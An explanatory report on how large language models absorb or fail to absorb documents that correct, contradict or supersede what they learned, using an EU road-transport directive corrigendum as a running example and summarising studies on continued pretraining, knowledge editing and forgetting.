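# How language models behave when new documents contradict or revise what they have learned

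## What it means for a new document to revise what a model has learned

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns about the world from documents such as web pages, books, scientific papers and laws. Documents go out of date, and some contain mistakes, so people publish new ones that contradict, correct, retract or supersede the old. This report calls such a new document a revising document. The old version is the claim as the model first learned it, and the new version is the claim as it appears in the revising document. A developer cannot make a trained model follow a revision by replacing the old document, as a library would replace a book. Further training may change the intended answer, leave it as it was, or alter answers about things the document does not cover.

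European road transport law provides a simple example. The European Union's *Directive 2002/15/EC* (2002) limits the working time of people who carry goods or passengers by road. Article 9(b) requires employers to keep records of that time for "at least two years" after the period they cover. The French text, *Directive 2002/15/CE* (2002), appeared in the Official Journal of 23 March 2002 with "au moins un an" (at least one year). A corrigendum, or official correction, later changed the French wording to two years. The case comes from Gracia's *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026), which measures how often such corrections fail to reach training datasets.

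### How documents end up in weights

A model's weights are the numbers inside it that training adjusts, often billions of them. Training software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software scores the result with a loss. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of how models can go on learning, give the standard form for a text of T tokens:

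$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

In the French sentence, the word after "Les registres sont conservés au moins" is "un". If the model gives "un" a probability of 0.1, that word adds about 2.3 to the summed loss; at 0.9, it adds about 0.1. The software calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, then shifts it slightly that way. Training changes these weights but doesn't store a separate copy of the sentence. The new weights make "un" more likely after those words and, if training goes well, make the model more likely to produce the same rule in other phrasings.

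The second effect is the one that matters for revisions. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) describe training as lossy compression and distinguish memorisation, which is tied to a particular sentence, from knowledge, which can be used in any wording. They trained small models (44 million weights by default) on invented biographies, then tested them on each person's facts in wordings the models had not seen for that person. The models first learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace was. Their progress then stalled for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people, before they learned to link individuals to their own attributes.

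Such models recall a fact about a person in several steps, according to an account that Zucchet and colleagues draw from earlier work. An early attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, gathers the parts of the person's name. Feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, then use the name to produce information about the person. A late attention layer picks out the attribute needed to continue the sentence.

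The feed-forward layers in this account somewhat resemble a lookup table, but this only partly justifies the hope of revising a fact by finding its entry and changing it. When Zucchet and colleagues trained their models further on new individuals, the associations stored in those layers for the old ones deteriorated quickly. *PRISM Edit* (2026), which traced recall by intervening inside models, found that early layers retrieve information about a subject regardless of date and later layers adjust it to the date in question. A fact that has changed over time may therefore have no single place where its current value is stored.

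Models can also forget a fact after learning it. *LMEnt* (2025) compared snapshots of models taken 20,000 training steps apart and found that the models both learned and forgot facts throughout training. They forgot roughly 5% even of the facts whose subject and answer had appeared together more than a thousand times between snapshots.

*KARLA* (2026) describes a language model that consults an external knowledge base as it writes. To test it, the researchers invented revisions by giving each chosen entity all the facts of another entity of the same type. Replacing the knowledge base gave 96.1% accuracy without any training, while models that had to absorb the same facts into their weights needed hundreds of training steps. Chen and colleagues write that updates to a model "do not merely append isolated facts" but disturb what it already encodes.

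### Ways of giving a model the new version

Pretraining is the first, very long round of next-token training on a broad collection of text. Continued pretraining trains a finished model the same way on new raw documents. Finetuning uses a smaller, chosen set of examples, often questions with the desired answers. In their ordinary form, continued pretraining and finetuning can both change every weight in the model.

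LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a form of finetuning that needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. Instead of multiplying by a weight matrix W, the model multiplies by W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, then B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W. Training so few numbers can still change many answers, because the model uses BA to process every prompt.

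Knowledge editing tries to update one chosen fact, often by calculating a change to a few weight matrices that should replace the old answer with the new one. The remaining option is to leave the weights unchanged and supply the revising document in context, meaning in the prompt along with the question. The model then has access to the new text, but only for that conversation.

### Four kinds of new document

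The answer a model should give after receiving a new document depends on how that document relates to the old version. The driver directive illustrates all the cases.

A new document may add facts without changing any that a model has already learned. For example, a 1985 regulation already covered driving times and rest periods when a 2002 directive added separate rules on other working time. A model that has updated correctly can answer questions about the new rules, and its answers about driving times and rest periods stay the same.

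A new document may contradict an older one without settling which is right. Someone who read the French text in 2002 and then the English one would have found that one gave two years and the other gave one, with no explanation in either. Neither text outranks the other, because all language versions of EU law are equally authentic (Biel and Pytel, 2020). The best update would register the conflict and lean toward one answer only as far as other evidence allows, such as the nine other language versions of the time. Experiments usually avoid this difficulty by stipulating that the new information is true. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026), for example, defines the goal as a model that answers questions about the new facts correctly while preserving its existing knowledge.

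A third kind of document reports a change in the world. The directive itself set 23 March 2009 as the date from which it applied to self-employed drivers. A document announcing their inclusion makes "the directive does not cover them" out of date, but that remains the right answer to a question about 2008. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, ask that a model keep both versions and give the newer one when the question calls for the latest information. But *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (2025), a survey, reports a scheme that sorts knowledge into time-invariant, outdated and new, and calls for removing the outdated knowledge, which seems to be a mistake when the world has changed.

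*History Matters* (Yin, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) showed that editing a new fact into a model can leave it unable to answer most questions about the fact it replaced. The study edited GPT-J, an older open model, with dated facts such as who held an office. Most came from a real knowledge base, and some were invented future facts. After single edits with a method called ROME, the model gave the new answer to 99.99% of questions in the form used for the edit, but correctly answered only 2.4% of dated questions about the earlier holder. Changing a model's weights need not have this effect. On the same benchmark, *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which combines continued pretraining with training on pairs of better and worse answers, reached 95.4% on these historical questions, although its training material included questions about the old facts.

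The last kind corrects or retracts an error, so the old version was never true. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, publishes consolidated texts of acts that were "amended or corrected", and amendments and corrections affect the past differently. Two trade bodies told CosmeticOBS, a cosmetics news service, that a corrigendum forms part of the original text and has no separate date of entry into force. On that reading, the answer to "What minimum did the directive set on the day of its publication?" is two years. If the legislature had amended the article instead, the answer would be one year. A retraction often supplies no replacement. The model should stop relying on the withdrawn paper without asserting the opposite of what the paper claimed, since journals also retract papers for plagiarism and duplicate publication.

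*Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) applies a similar distinction to editing documents. It uses "revision" for improving an English Wikipedia article from editions in other languages, and "update" for bringing a report into line with sources that have changed. Real documents often combine different kinds of change. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, collected 1,709 revisions of recommendations in clinical guidelines and found twelve forms of change. Additions were the most common, at 541. Other revisions altered a dose, a threshold or the group of patients the advice applies to, and left the rest of the recommendation unchanged.

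### What should follow from the corrected directive, and what can go wrong

Once a model has learned the correction, its direct answer in French should be "at least two years", and any advice that depends on that answer should change too. Suppose a haulier asks whether it may delete working-time records for a period that ended eighteen months ago. The corrected directive rules this out, which the old version did not. Good advice would also tell the haulier to check national law, because the directive is addressed to member states and Article 10 lets them set stricter protections for drivers.

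The model should keep much more of what it learned than it revises. The French text of 23 March 2002 did say one year, and a model asked about that printing should still give that figure. Average weekly working time still may not exceed 48 hours, though a single week may reach 60 if the four-month average stays within 48. Drivers still may not work more than six hours without a break, and the daily limit is still ten hours when they work at night.

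Against that standard, an update can turn out in several ways, some of which can occur together:

- The intended answer and the advice change, and everything else stays put.
- The model goes on answering one year. It may have learned the new version all the same: *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found that, for 4 to 10% of the real changes of office-holder it retained for study, four open models favoured the older holder although the newer was recoverable.
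- The direct answer changes and the advice does not. Li and Goyal gave Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B continued pretraining on invented news about a thousand real entities. A model might learn that the clothing chain H&M had left Russia and still recommend its shop in Moscow. On questions that required such reasoning, every version scored below 2%.
- The model states the new version but confirms both when asked. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, saw this after they retrained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion weights on changed answers to invented facts.
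- The answer takes up part of the revision, or blends old and new. This happens even in context. Given the old recommendation and the updated guideline, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model that Zeng and colleagues tested, recognised 98.0% of these real revisions and fully incorporated 77.9%.
- The history disappears, as it did in the edited GPT-J, and the model no longer knows that the French text ever said one year.
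- The model gives some third figure, such as five years. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) calls an answer that matches no recorded version confabulation, and keeps it apart from answers that were once right.
- Answers about connected facts change, which is a ripple effect. The advice about deleting records ought to change in this way. The retention period in some other law ought not to.
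- Correct answers become wrong although the revision gives no reason for it, for example the 48-hour average. This is collateral damage.

A test that asks only about the record-keeping period would miss most of these. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark about Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, has a better design for testing a real change. It stores the pre-reform answers alongside the current ones and includes, as controls, administrative units that the reform did not change.

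### What "unpredictable" and "belief" mean

The result of an update is unpredictable in the sense that nobody can predict it from the revising document's text alone. It also depends on what the model knew before, the form of the training data and any later training. The result is still not random, and a developer who can examine the model and its training data, and test the model before and after the update, may be able to predict much of it.

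A model that learned Article 9 from the English text may have little to revise. Frequency also matters, because Li and Goyal note that next-token training favours what a model has read often over what is recent. Prior knowledge also limits what invented revisions can show. *Parallel Universes* points out that a made-up change to a fixed fact clashes with everything correlated with it, so the model may fail for reasons that no real revision would produce. In one widely used collection of such conflicts, Li and Goyal judged more than 40% of the time-based facts logically impossible, such as an award to someone already dead.

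Davidson and colleagues retrained the models only on paraphrases of the new answer, without any statement that the old one was wrong. They give this omission as the reason the models kept confirming the old answer. Similarly, a news report that names a new chief executive seldom adds that statements about the previous one no longer hold.

In another part of the same study, after the models had learned a set of invented facts, Davidson and colleagues trained them further on unrelated real ones. The models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. When the models were first learning the facts, a developer could not have located the gap between the two abilities from the training loss.

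Results like these make it hard to say what a model believes. "Belief" here means a consistent pattern in a model's answers and in its internal signals (the numbers it computes while processing text). The term doesn't imply inner experience. A model has no settled belief about Article 9 in this sense if it answers "two years" to an open question and then agrees that the minimum is one year.

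## What training does when a document contradicts the model

Training software handles a revising document exactly as it handles any other text, by changing the weights to make each next word in the document more probable. Any effect on the old version is a by-product. In the earlier French sentence, for example, the model favours "un" but the next word in the corrected text is "deux", so training makes "deux" more probable.

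### How the old answer loses ground

Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a score, z, for every possible next token. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the next word in the document is y, the loss at that position is

$$\ell = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The gradient records how fast the loss changes as each score rises. The first term contributes −1 for the score of y and nothing for the others. The second contributes p_i for every score, including that of y. *Distribution-Aligned Decoding for Efficient LLM Task Adaptation* (2025) sets out this derivation, which ends in a simple rule:

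$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} p_i - 1 & \text{if } i = y \\ p_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training pushes each score against its gradient, so it pushes the score of the document's word up in proportion to 1 − p_y and every other word's score down in proportion to that word's current probability. The upward push equals the sum of the downward pushes.

Now compare two models that both give "deux" a probability of 0.02. The first has learned the old version well: "un" holds 0.90, and many other words share the remaining 0.08. The second has no favourite, and 50 answers, "deux" among them, hold 0.02 each. The loss is the same for both, −log 0.02, or about 3.91. The squared gradient, a common measure of how strongly a training example pulls, is not:

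$$\text{old answer at } 0.90:\quad 0.98^2 + 0.90^2 \approx 1.77$$

$$\text{50 answers at } 0.02:\quad 0.98^2 + 49 \times 0.02^2 \approx 0.98$$

Training pushes "deux" up equally in both cases. In the first model, nearly all of the downward push is on one established answer, while in the second it is spread thinly across 49 answers.

Suppose, to simplify, that the software could change the scores directly and moved each by the full size of its gradient. In the first model, the probability of "deux" would rise from 0.02 to 0.11 and that of "un" would fall from 0.90 to 0.73. The combined probability of all other words would double from 0.08 to 0.16, because lowering the score for "un" leaves more probability for every other word. In the second model, "deux" would reach only 0.05.

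This arithmetic suggests that contradicting facts should be easier to learn, but real models take longer to learn them. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025) also found that they destroy far more existing knowledge than facts that contradict nothing. The two-model example shows how answers compete at one position, but it doesn't by itself explain damage elsewhere. Training software changes weights rather than scores, so the effect on another question depends on how much that question relies on the same weights. The difference in pull is also modest, because the squared gradient with respect to the scores at one position can never exceed 2, however confident the model was.

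Still, confident contradictions seem to cause a disproportionate share of the damage in at least one setting. The loss is the same in the two cases, but they differ in entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability. Entropy is 3.91 for the model with 50 equal answers, and about 0.5 for the other if eight words share its remaining 0.08 equally. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for tokens with both low probability and low entropy, which they call "Confident Conflicts". When they ignored the loss on tokens in the lowest 15% on both measures, the usual decline in general skills nearly disappeared.

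The main experiments finetuned Qwen and GLM models of 4 to 32 billion weights on worked solutions to maths problems, not on revised facts. Many such conflicts may concern style more than truth, as when a model has to call a ball a "truncated icosahedron". But when a document revises a rule, the filter would skip tokens like "Deux", so the model would keep the old rule.

### The loss has no term for "supersedes"

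The training formula has no term for whether a document is newer, more official or a correction. If a notice includes the statement that it replaces the text of 23 March, training treats that statement as more words to predict. The statement can serve as context for the words after it, but it doesn't reduce the weight that training gives to other documents with the old wording.

Suppose a training set contains 30 French documents with the one-year rule and 10 with the two-year rule, in random order, and nothing in the preceding text distinguishes them. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the new version. The average loss on that word is

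$$L(q) = -\tfrac{30}{40}\log(1-q) - \tfrac{10}{40}\log q$$

which is lowest at q = 0.25. The gradient leads to the same place. Averaged over the documents, it equals the model's probability minus the share of documents with that answer, so it vanishes only when the two match. At q = 0.25 the loss is 0.56. A model that had accepted the correction, and gave it 0.90, would have a loss of 1.75, and further training on this mixture would pull it back towards the error. A chatbot that always picks the most probable word would answer "one year" every time.

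*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether training favours true statements, perhaps because they fit better with everything else. The models had 3.5 million to 3.08 billion weights and were trained from scratch on maths problems with correct solutions and invented wrong ones. When the wrong solutions all followed one false rule and were as common as the correct ones, the models split their probability almost evenly between the two. The correct solution's share was 44 to 49% in models of up to 86 million weights and 49 to 51% in larger ones. It was slightly under half in the smaller models because the false solutions were shorter. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the models preferred it in 72% of comparisons, and when it supplied 80%, they preferred it in 90%.

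Random errors did worse than consistent ones. In a model with 86 million weights, the correct solution received 59% of the probability when it competed with random errors. The truth also had a slight advantage over one consistent false rule, which spoiled only the first multiplication in a calculation. But an outdated claim usually looks more like Krestnikov's main case of consistent errors. Thirty documents that agree on "one year" are consistent with each other, so a model has little basis for discounting them.

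The order of training changes the result. If a developer trains a finished model only on the 10 new documents, the 30 old ones no longer affect the best fit, which gives "two years" a probability of 1. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) derived that, for a simplified model with a single layer, the new text entirely determines the answers after enough training on it alone.

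Replay, which mixes old training material into the update, gives a weighted average instead. Wang and colleagues recommend it because it protects old knowledge, and their tests on models with 160 million and 500 million parameters support this. Those tests mostly used invented biographies, in which facts about the new people did not contradict facts about the old ones. When a fact has changed, the same formula implies that replay keeps the model from fully adopting the new version. If 20% of the relevant text is replayed material with the old version, the model's probability for the new version should settle at 0.8 rather than 1.

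Context also affects the result. If the one-year documents have 2002 in their headings and the others have a later date, a model can give "un" after the 2002 heading and "deux" after the later one. The loss on that word then approaches zero instead of 0.56, so the best fit keeps both versions and uses the date to choose between them. *Engram Injection* (2026) trains for this explicitly, with a loss that stays above zero until the old value is clearly more probable before the update date and the new value is clearly more probable after it. Whether a model learns to use such signals of date and source from ordinary documents is a separate question.

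### Falling loss, unsteady recall

According to this theory, long training on new versions alone should make a model adopt them. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) tested this with real revisions. They chose 100 people and places from the Wikipedia pages in Dolma, an open collection of pretraining text. For each, they took the main page and the 99 other pages that mentioned it most often. After removing duplicates, they had 9,171 pages, which they replaced with the latest revisions, downloaded on 2 January 2025.

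They then further pretrained three models on the revised pages for ten epochs, or complete passes, using LoRA. One was OLMo 7B Instruct, whose original training data, Dolma, included the older pages. The others were Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, whose training data is not public but probably overlaps with Dolma.

After every epoch, the models answered the same 1,000 questions, ten for each person or place. GPT-4o drafted the questions from the current main pages, and the researchers chose and checked the final set. The score, recall, is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's reply. The questions do not test contradictions alone. OLMo scored 41% before this training, so many of the questions probably concern facts that the revisions did not change.

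The results for ordinary LoRA training are below. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so it falls whenever the loss does.

| | Before | Epoch 2 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 6 | Epoch 8 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B, recall (%) | 41 | 45 | 41 | 39 | 38 | 35 |
| OLMo 7B, perplexity | – | 8.28 | 8.05 | 7.89 | 7.76 | 7.65 |
| Llama 8B, recall (%) | 52 | 52 | 48 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
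| Llama 8B, perplexity | – | 7.16 | 6.54 | 6.12 | 5.80 | 5.56 |
| Llama 1B, recall (%) | 30 | 35 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Llama 1B, perplexity | – | 11.66 | 11.06 | 10.73 | 10.49 | 10.30 |

Perplexity fell steadily in all three models, but recall changed differently in each. OLMo gained four points, then lost ten. Llama 8B dipped, recovered and finished one point below its starting level. Mousavi and colleagues describe brief gains followed by declines as the general pattern. The smallest model fits this pattern less well, since its average rose by ten points and was still at that level at the end.

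Average recall can stay stable even when what a model remembers changes a lot. The researchers counted a person or place as learned once recall reached 60%. Between the ninth and tenth epochs, OLMo learned four, kept nine and forgot seven. Some of this is probably noise, because each person or place had only ten questions, so a single answer can move one across the 60% threshold.

The loss can fall while recall also falls because the loss averages over every token on every page, and revised facts occupy very few of them. On a page of 1,000 tokens, raising the probability of one revised word from 0.02 to 0.90 lowers the loss at that position by about 3.8 but the page's average loss by only 0.004. OLMo's average loss fell by about 0.08 between the second and tenth epochs, about twenty times as much. Better prediction of names, phrasing and unrevised sentences could account for the entire drop.

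A model can assign a high probability to the sentence stating a fact and still fail questions about it, so the loss on that sentence doesn't show whether the model can use the fact. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained Qwen3-4B on twenty invented facts, one after another, most of which conflicted with common knowledge. When they trained each fact as a repeated statement, the model later failed every question about a fact in 54 cases. In those cases, the sentence stating the fact still kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model first learned it.

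The same experiment suggests one reason why models in the Wikipedia study gained and lost facts during training. After training on repeated statements, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts, compared with 46% after training on 24 varied examples of each fact. A further test showed that the wording of the later training text accounted for most of this difference. The Wikipedia study's models trained on identical pages in every epoch, so each pass may have weakened what they had learned from other pages, though nobody has tested this explanation on the Wikipedia data.

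According to Mousavi and colleagues, the strongest predictor of whether a model learns and keeps updated facts about a person or place is how often that person or place appears in the pretraining data. Half of the 100 people and places in their study were very common, such as France and Barack Obama. Those in the "low-frequency" half, such as Theresa May and Nagpur, still appeared in at least 1,000 documents each. At OLMo's peak under ordinary LoRA, recall had risen by six points for the common half and two points for the rarer half.

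This finding is better supported by the 60% threshold than by the size of the gains. At its peak, Llama 1B had improved by twelve points on the common half and eleven on the rarer half. Under one of the other training methods, OLMo improved by nine points on the rarer half and seven on the common half. The rarer half starts about 16 points lower in every model, so fewer of its members reach 60% after a similar gain. The study also provides no evidence about truly obscure subjects, which many corrections concern.

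### More training, other methods and the document itself

To test whether ten epochs had been too few, Mousavi and colleagues trained Llama 1B for 100 epochs on only the 100 main pages, leaving out the less relevant text. Recall peaked at 37 to 38% between the third and fifth epochs, then fell to between 20 and 23%, below the 30% that the model had scored without any update. Perplexity had levelled off early and did not reflect the drop in recall.

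Ten epochs of ordinary LoRA training also lowered the models' average score across MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, and SocialIQA, which covers everyday social situations. The average fell from 64% to 56% for OLMo, from 72% to 44% for Llama 8B and from 50% to 26% for Llama 1B. These drops probably overstate the loss of knowledge. Llama 1B ended at 27% on SocialIQA, below the 33% expected from guessing among three options. It may have stopped answering in the required format, which would not be surprising after long training on plain encyclopedia text.

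Four variations on the training method did not remove the trade-off. Tagging the names in the text gave OLMo small early gains that later disappeared, as did concentrating each epoch on whatever the model had not yet learned. A penalty for departing from the original model's predictions kept OLMo's other skills within two points of where they began, but recall never rose by more than two points. OLMo's best result came from a penalty for departing from the previous epoch's model. Recall reached 49% at the second epoch but had fallen to 42% by the tenth.

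These results may depend on settings that a more careful developer would change. Mousavi and colleagues chose their learning rates, which control the size of each training step, partly for low perplexity, which turned out to be a poor guide. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), which presents continued pretraining as a way to update knowledge "Without Catastrophic Forgetting", tried a range of learning rates for each model and reported the best-performing one. It also counted answers that went from wrong to right separately from those that went from right to wrong. Separate counts show whether an average gain of ten points came from ten gained and none lost, or from thirty gained and twenty lost.

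To look for a cause, Mousavi and colleagues examined Llama 1B's circuits, the internal connections that contribute most to a particular kind of answer. They used a single prompt, about the current head of state, with 16 countries, and kept the 50,000 connections with the largest estimated contributions. After one epoch, the circuit had lost most of its original connections, and its overlap with the original circuit kept shrinking. They also tested how often circuits from different stages ranked the right name among the top ten predictions, and the scores rose and fell between epochs, much as recall had.

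The paper concludes that training keeps rebuilding the model's pathways for recall instead of strengthening a stable set. That is plausible, but the evidence is limited to one small model and one type of question, and the pathways can change without changing the answer. The answer key also lists heads of state for the United States, Poland and Ireland who took office after the stated download date of the revised pages, so those pages could not have taught the model that they held the post.

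The study's clearest comparison is with the original models, given the relevant revised page in context but no further training. OLMo reached 60% recall on 42 of the 100 people and places, Llama 8B on 73 and Llama 1B on 52. The best trained versions reached it on only 33, 43 and 23, even though the researchers had picked those versions by their scores on the same questions, which inflates their results. The pages therefore contained usable answers that training had failed to teach the models.

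The task is harder when a search program has to find the right page among all the pages, and the counts were then 25, 51 and 39. Both Llama models still had higher counts than their trained versions, but OLMo's count was lower than its trained version's, even though its average recall was equal or better.

### Answers that match neither version

The Wikipedia study shows only how recall changes overall. An appendix to *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2025) examines what a model outputs in place of an answer it used to get right. The researchers took 400 true facts for each of five relations, such as a country's capital, a person's mother or a book's author, and invented a false version of each fact, such as Paris being the capital of Germany. They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on the false versions.

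Wu and colleagues' method has two phases. The model first memorises pairs such as "Germany" and "Paris", joined by a new token that has no meaning. It then trains on ordinary wordings of the relation, such as "The capital of Germany is", which teach it that the token stands for that relation. They tested the trained model with ten unfamiliar wordings for each relation.

Before this training the model could answer 30% of the true facts. Of these known facts, it afterwards gave

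- only the false version for 29.1%
- both versions for 37.2%
- only the original for 12.2%
- neither version for 21.4%.

The model gave the false version for 55.6% of the facts it had previously failed to state correctly, neither version for 37.2%, and the true version for the remaining 7.1%.

The model gave the false answer for 66.3% of the facts it already knew, more often than for the facts it didn't know. It also still gave the original answer for about half of the known facts, usually as well as the false one. Because the scoring accepts an answer that appears anywhere in the generated text, it is unclear whether the model answered differently when the wording changed or gave both answers in one long reply.

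The 21.4% are the most troubling because the model lost a correct answer and did not learn the one it was trained on. The single-word calculation offers a possible reason. Lowering the probability of "Berlin" frees probability for every other answer, and "Paris" may not receive all of it, particularly in a wording that the training never used. Wu and colleagues don't determine the cause and call for further study.

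Contradiction may not have caused all of those losses. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues trained the same model on invented facts about made-up people and places, which contradicted nothing. Its accuracy on real facts in the same five relations still fell from 10% to 5% at a learning rate slightly below the one they give for their experiments, though it rose at the lowest rates. They would have needed to train a second copy of the model in the same way, on an equal number of new facts that contradicted nothing it had learned, to find out how many of the 21.4% were lost because of the contradiction.

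## Loss of knowledge unrelated to the revision

Training a model on a revision can damage its knowledge of unrelated subjects. For example, a model trained on the two-year rule for drivers' records might then give the wrong author for *Middlemarch*. Training on a document that contradicts nothing can also cause this damage, because any training changes weights that many answers depend on. To find out whether contradiction makes the damage worse, researchers have to compare two updates of similar size and form, one that contradicts what the model has learned and one that only adds to it.

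### Contradictions and additions in GPT-2

*In Praise of Stubbornness* makes this comparison on three older open models: GPT-2 small (about 124 million weights), GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) and GPT-J (6 billion). Each fact was a single sentence, such as one stating someone's mother tongue. Some facts came from CounterFact, a standard collection for testing knowledge editing. Others were CounterFact sentences that GPT-3.5 rewrote to be about imaginary people and places, so that no model could already know them.

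The main experiment had three steps:

1. Train the model on 2,000 facts.
2. Train it on 1,000 new facts that contradict none of the 2,000, then test the 2,000 again.
3. Train it on 1,000 sentences that contradict the new facts from step 2, then test the 2,000 again. None of these sentences concerns any of the 2,000.

GPT-2 small still recalled about 93% of the 2,000 facts after the additions, and 18% after the contradictions. It had learned 99% of the new versions in the wording used for training, but only 44% in a paraphrase.

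The researchers also tried 10 and 100 contradictions, and they tried to protect the old facts by letting training change only part of the model. While the model learned the 2,000 facts, they added up the gradients at each neuron (one of the small units that make up a layer). They called the neurons with the smallest totals "plastic", since the old facts seemed to rely on them least. Other runs changed only the neurons with the largest gradients for the new text. The results for GPT-2 small, averaged over five runs, were:

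| Neurons that training could change | Contradictions | Unrelated facts kept (%) | New versions learned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 11 | 100 |
| All | 100 | 24 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 18 | 99 |
| 8,000 least used | 10 | 91 | 2 |
| 8,000 least used | 100 | 43 | 6 |
| 8,000 least used | 1,000 | 22 | 28 |
| 20,000 least used | 10 | 74 | 75 |
| 20,000 least used | 100 | 32 | 59 |
| 20,000 least used | 1,000 | 8 | 100 |
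| 8,000 most active for the new text | 10 | 60 | 99 |
| 8,000 most active for the new text | 100 | 54 | 97 |
| 8,000 most active for the new text | 1,000 | 20 | 100 |

Restricting changes to little-used neurons had worked well for additions. With up to 20,000 of these neurons, the model kept more than 98% of the old facts, although it needed more neurons to learn the new ones. The restriction mostly failed for contradictions, because the model either kept the old facts and learned almost nothing, or learned the new versions and lost the old facts. With 1,000 contradictions and 20,000 little-used neurons, it kept fewer old facts than when training could change everything. Confining the changes to the neurons most active for the new text helped more when there were few contradictions, but the model still kept only 60% of the old facts, compared with more than 98% for additions.

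Two results in the table are hard to explain if each contradiction separately destroys some of the old facts. When training could change all neurons, 10 contradictions erased at least as many old facts as 1,000 did. When training could change only 8,000 little-used neurons, 100 contradictions erased more than half of the old facts, although the model learned just 6% of the new versions. The loss therefore didn't depend on the model learning the revision. GPT-2 XL also lost old facts in runs where it failed to learn the new ones.

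Existing editing methods did no better. With 1,000 contradictions, a model edited with ROME kept 15% of the unrelated facts and learned 16% of the new versions. A model edited with MEMIT, a related method for changing many facts at once, kept 61% and learned 20%.

According to the paper, the larger models followed the same pattern: additions did little harm and contradictions did a lot. The evidence that additions do little harm is limited, though, because the 2,000 tracked facts are a tiny part of GPT-2 XL's knowledge. The researchers warn that additions may have damaged other knowledge that nobody tested.

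The experiment also differs from a real revision. The model had only just learned both the contradicted facts and the tested facts, by finetuning on single sentences. Knowledge learned from thousands of documents in pretraining may be more durable. The contradictions also came one round later than the additions, so the model had gone longer without training on the 2,000 facts. The fairest comparison would be a third round of 1,000 further additions. Still, the first round of additions caused a drop of about seven points, so one more round seems unlikely to cause a drop of seventy-five.

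### Spotting a contradiction before training on it

If contradictions do extra harm, a developer would want to find them in advance. The same researchers trained a small, separate classifier to sort sentences into novel, familiar and contradicting, using measurements of GPT-2's internal activity and of the gradients each sentence produced. It was right 94.7% of the time with an ordinary pretrained model and 99.5% with one finetuned on the familiar facts.

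The internal measurements were unnecessary, because a classifier that used only the model's output probabilities reached 98.3% on the pretrained model. Using just four numbers, which recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the last few words and to the whole sentence, gave 85.2%.

These scores probably overstate how well the method works. Many of the novel sentences were about things like the "Floating Academia of Zephyria", so the classifier could have learned to recognise odd names rather than novelty. The contradictions were short sentences with the disputed word near the end, whereas the corrected directive changes one number in a long legal text. The classifier also can't distinguish corrections from mistakes, because both disagree with what the model learned. A developer could use it to find documents that need special care, but the researchers left its use in training to later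 work.

### Twenty facts written one after another

The GPT-2 experiments changed what the sentences claimed but kept their form the same. O'Neill and colleagues instead taught Qwen3-4B the same twenty invented facts in two different forms of text. One of these facts was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C.

In one version, the model trained repeatedly on the same statement in two fixed formats. In the other, it trained on 24 different examples: rewordings, questions with answers, consequences in a small scenario, and contrasts with the ordinary belief. For each fact, the researchers trained a fresh LoRA and merged it into the weights before training on the next. They tested the model with new questions, some of which required using the fact, such as how to turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid.

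The final results for the first nineteen facts were 1% with repeated statements and 46% with varied examples. A second set of invented facts gave fairly similar results, 3% and 37%.

One could suppose that varied examples simply plant a fact more firmly. To check, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact, then ten later facts, and chose the form of each stage separately. They did this for 24 different first facts, with three runs of each. Accuracy on the first fact at the end was:

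| Form of the first fact | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Changing the form of the later facts made a difference of about 38 points, while changing the form of the first fact made a difference of only about 2 points, in the wrong direction and well within the margin of error. How much of a fact survived therefore depended mostly on what the model read afterwards. If a developer carefully teaches a model the two-year rule this month, that offers little protection against a crude update about something else next month.

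When the model had trained on repeated statements and failed every question about a fact, 69% of its wrong answers included something from a fact it had studied later. This suggests that newer facts interfere with recall of the old one, more than that the old one has been erased.

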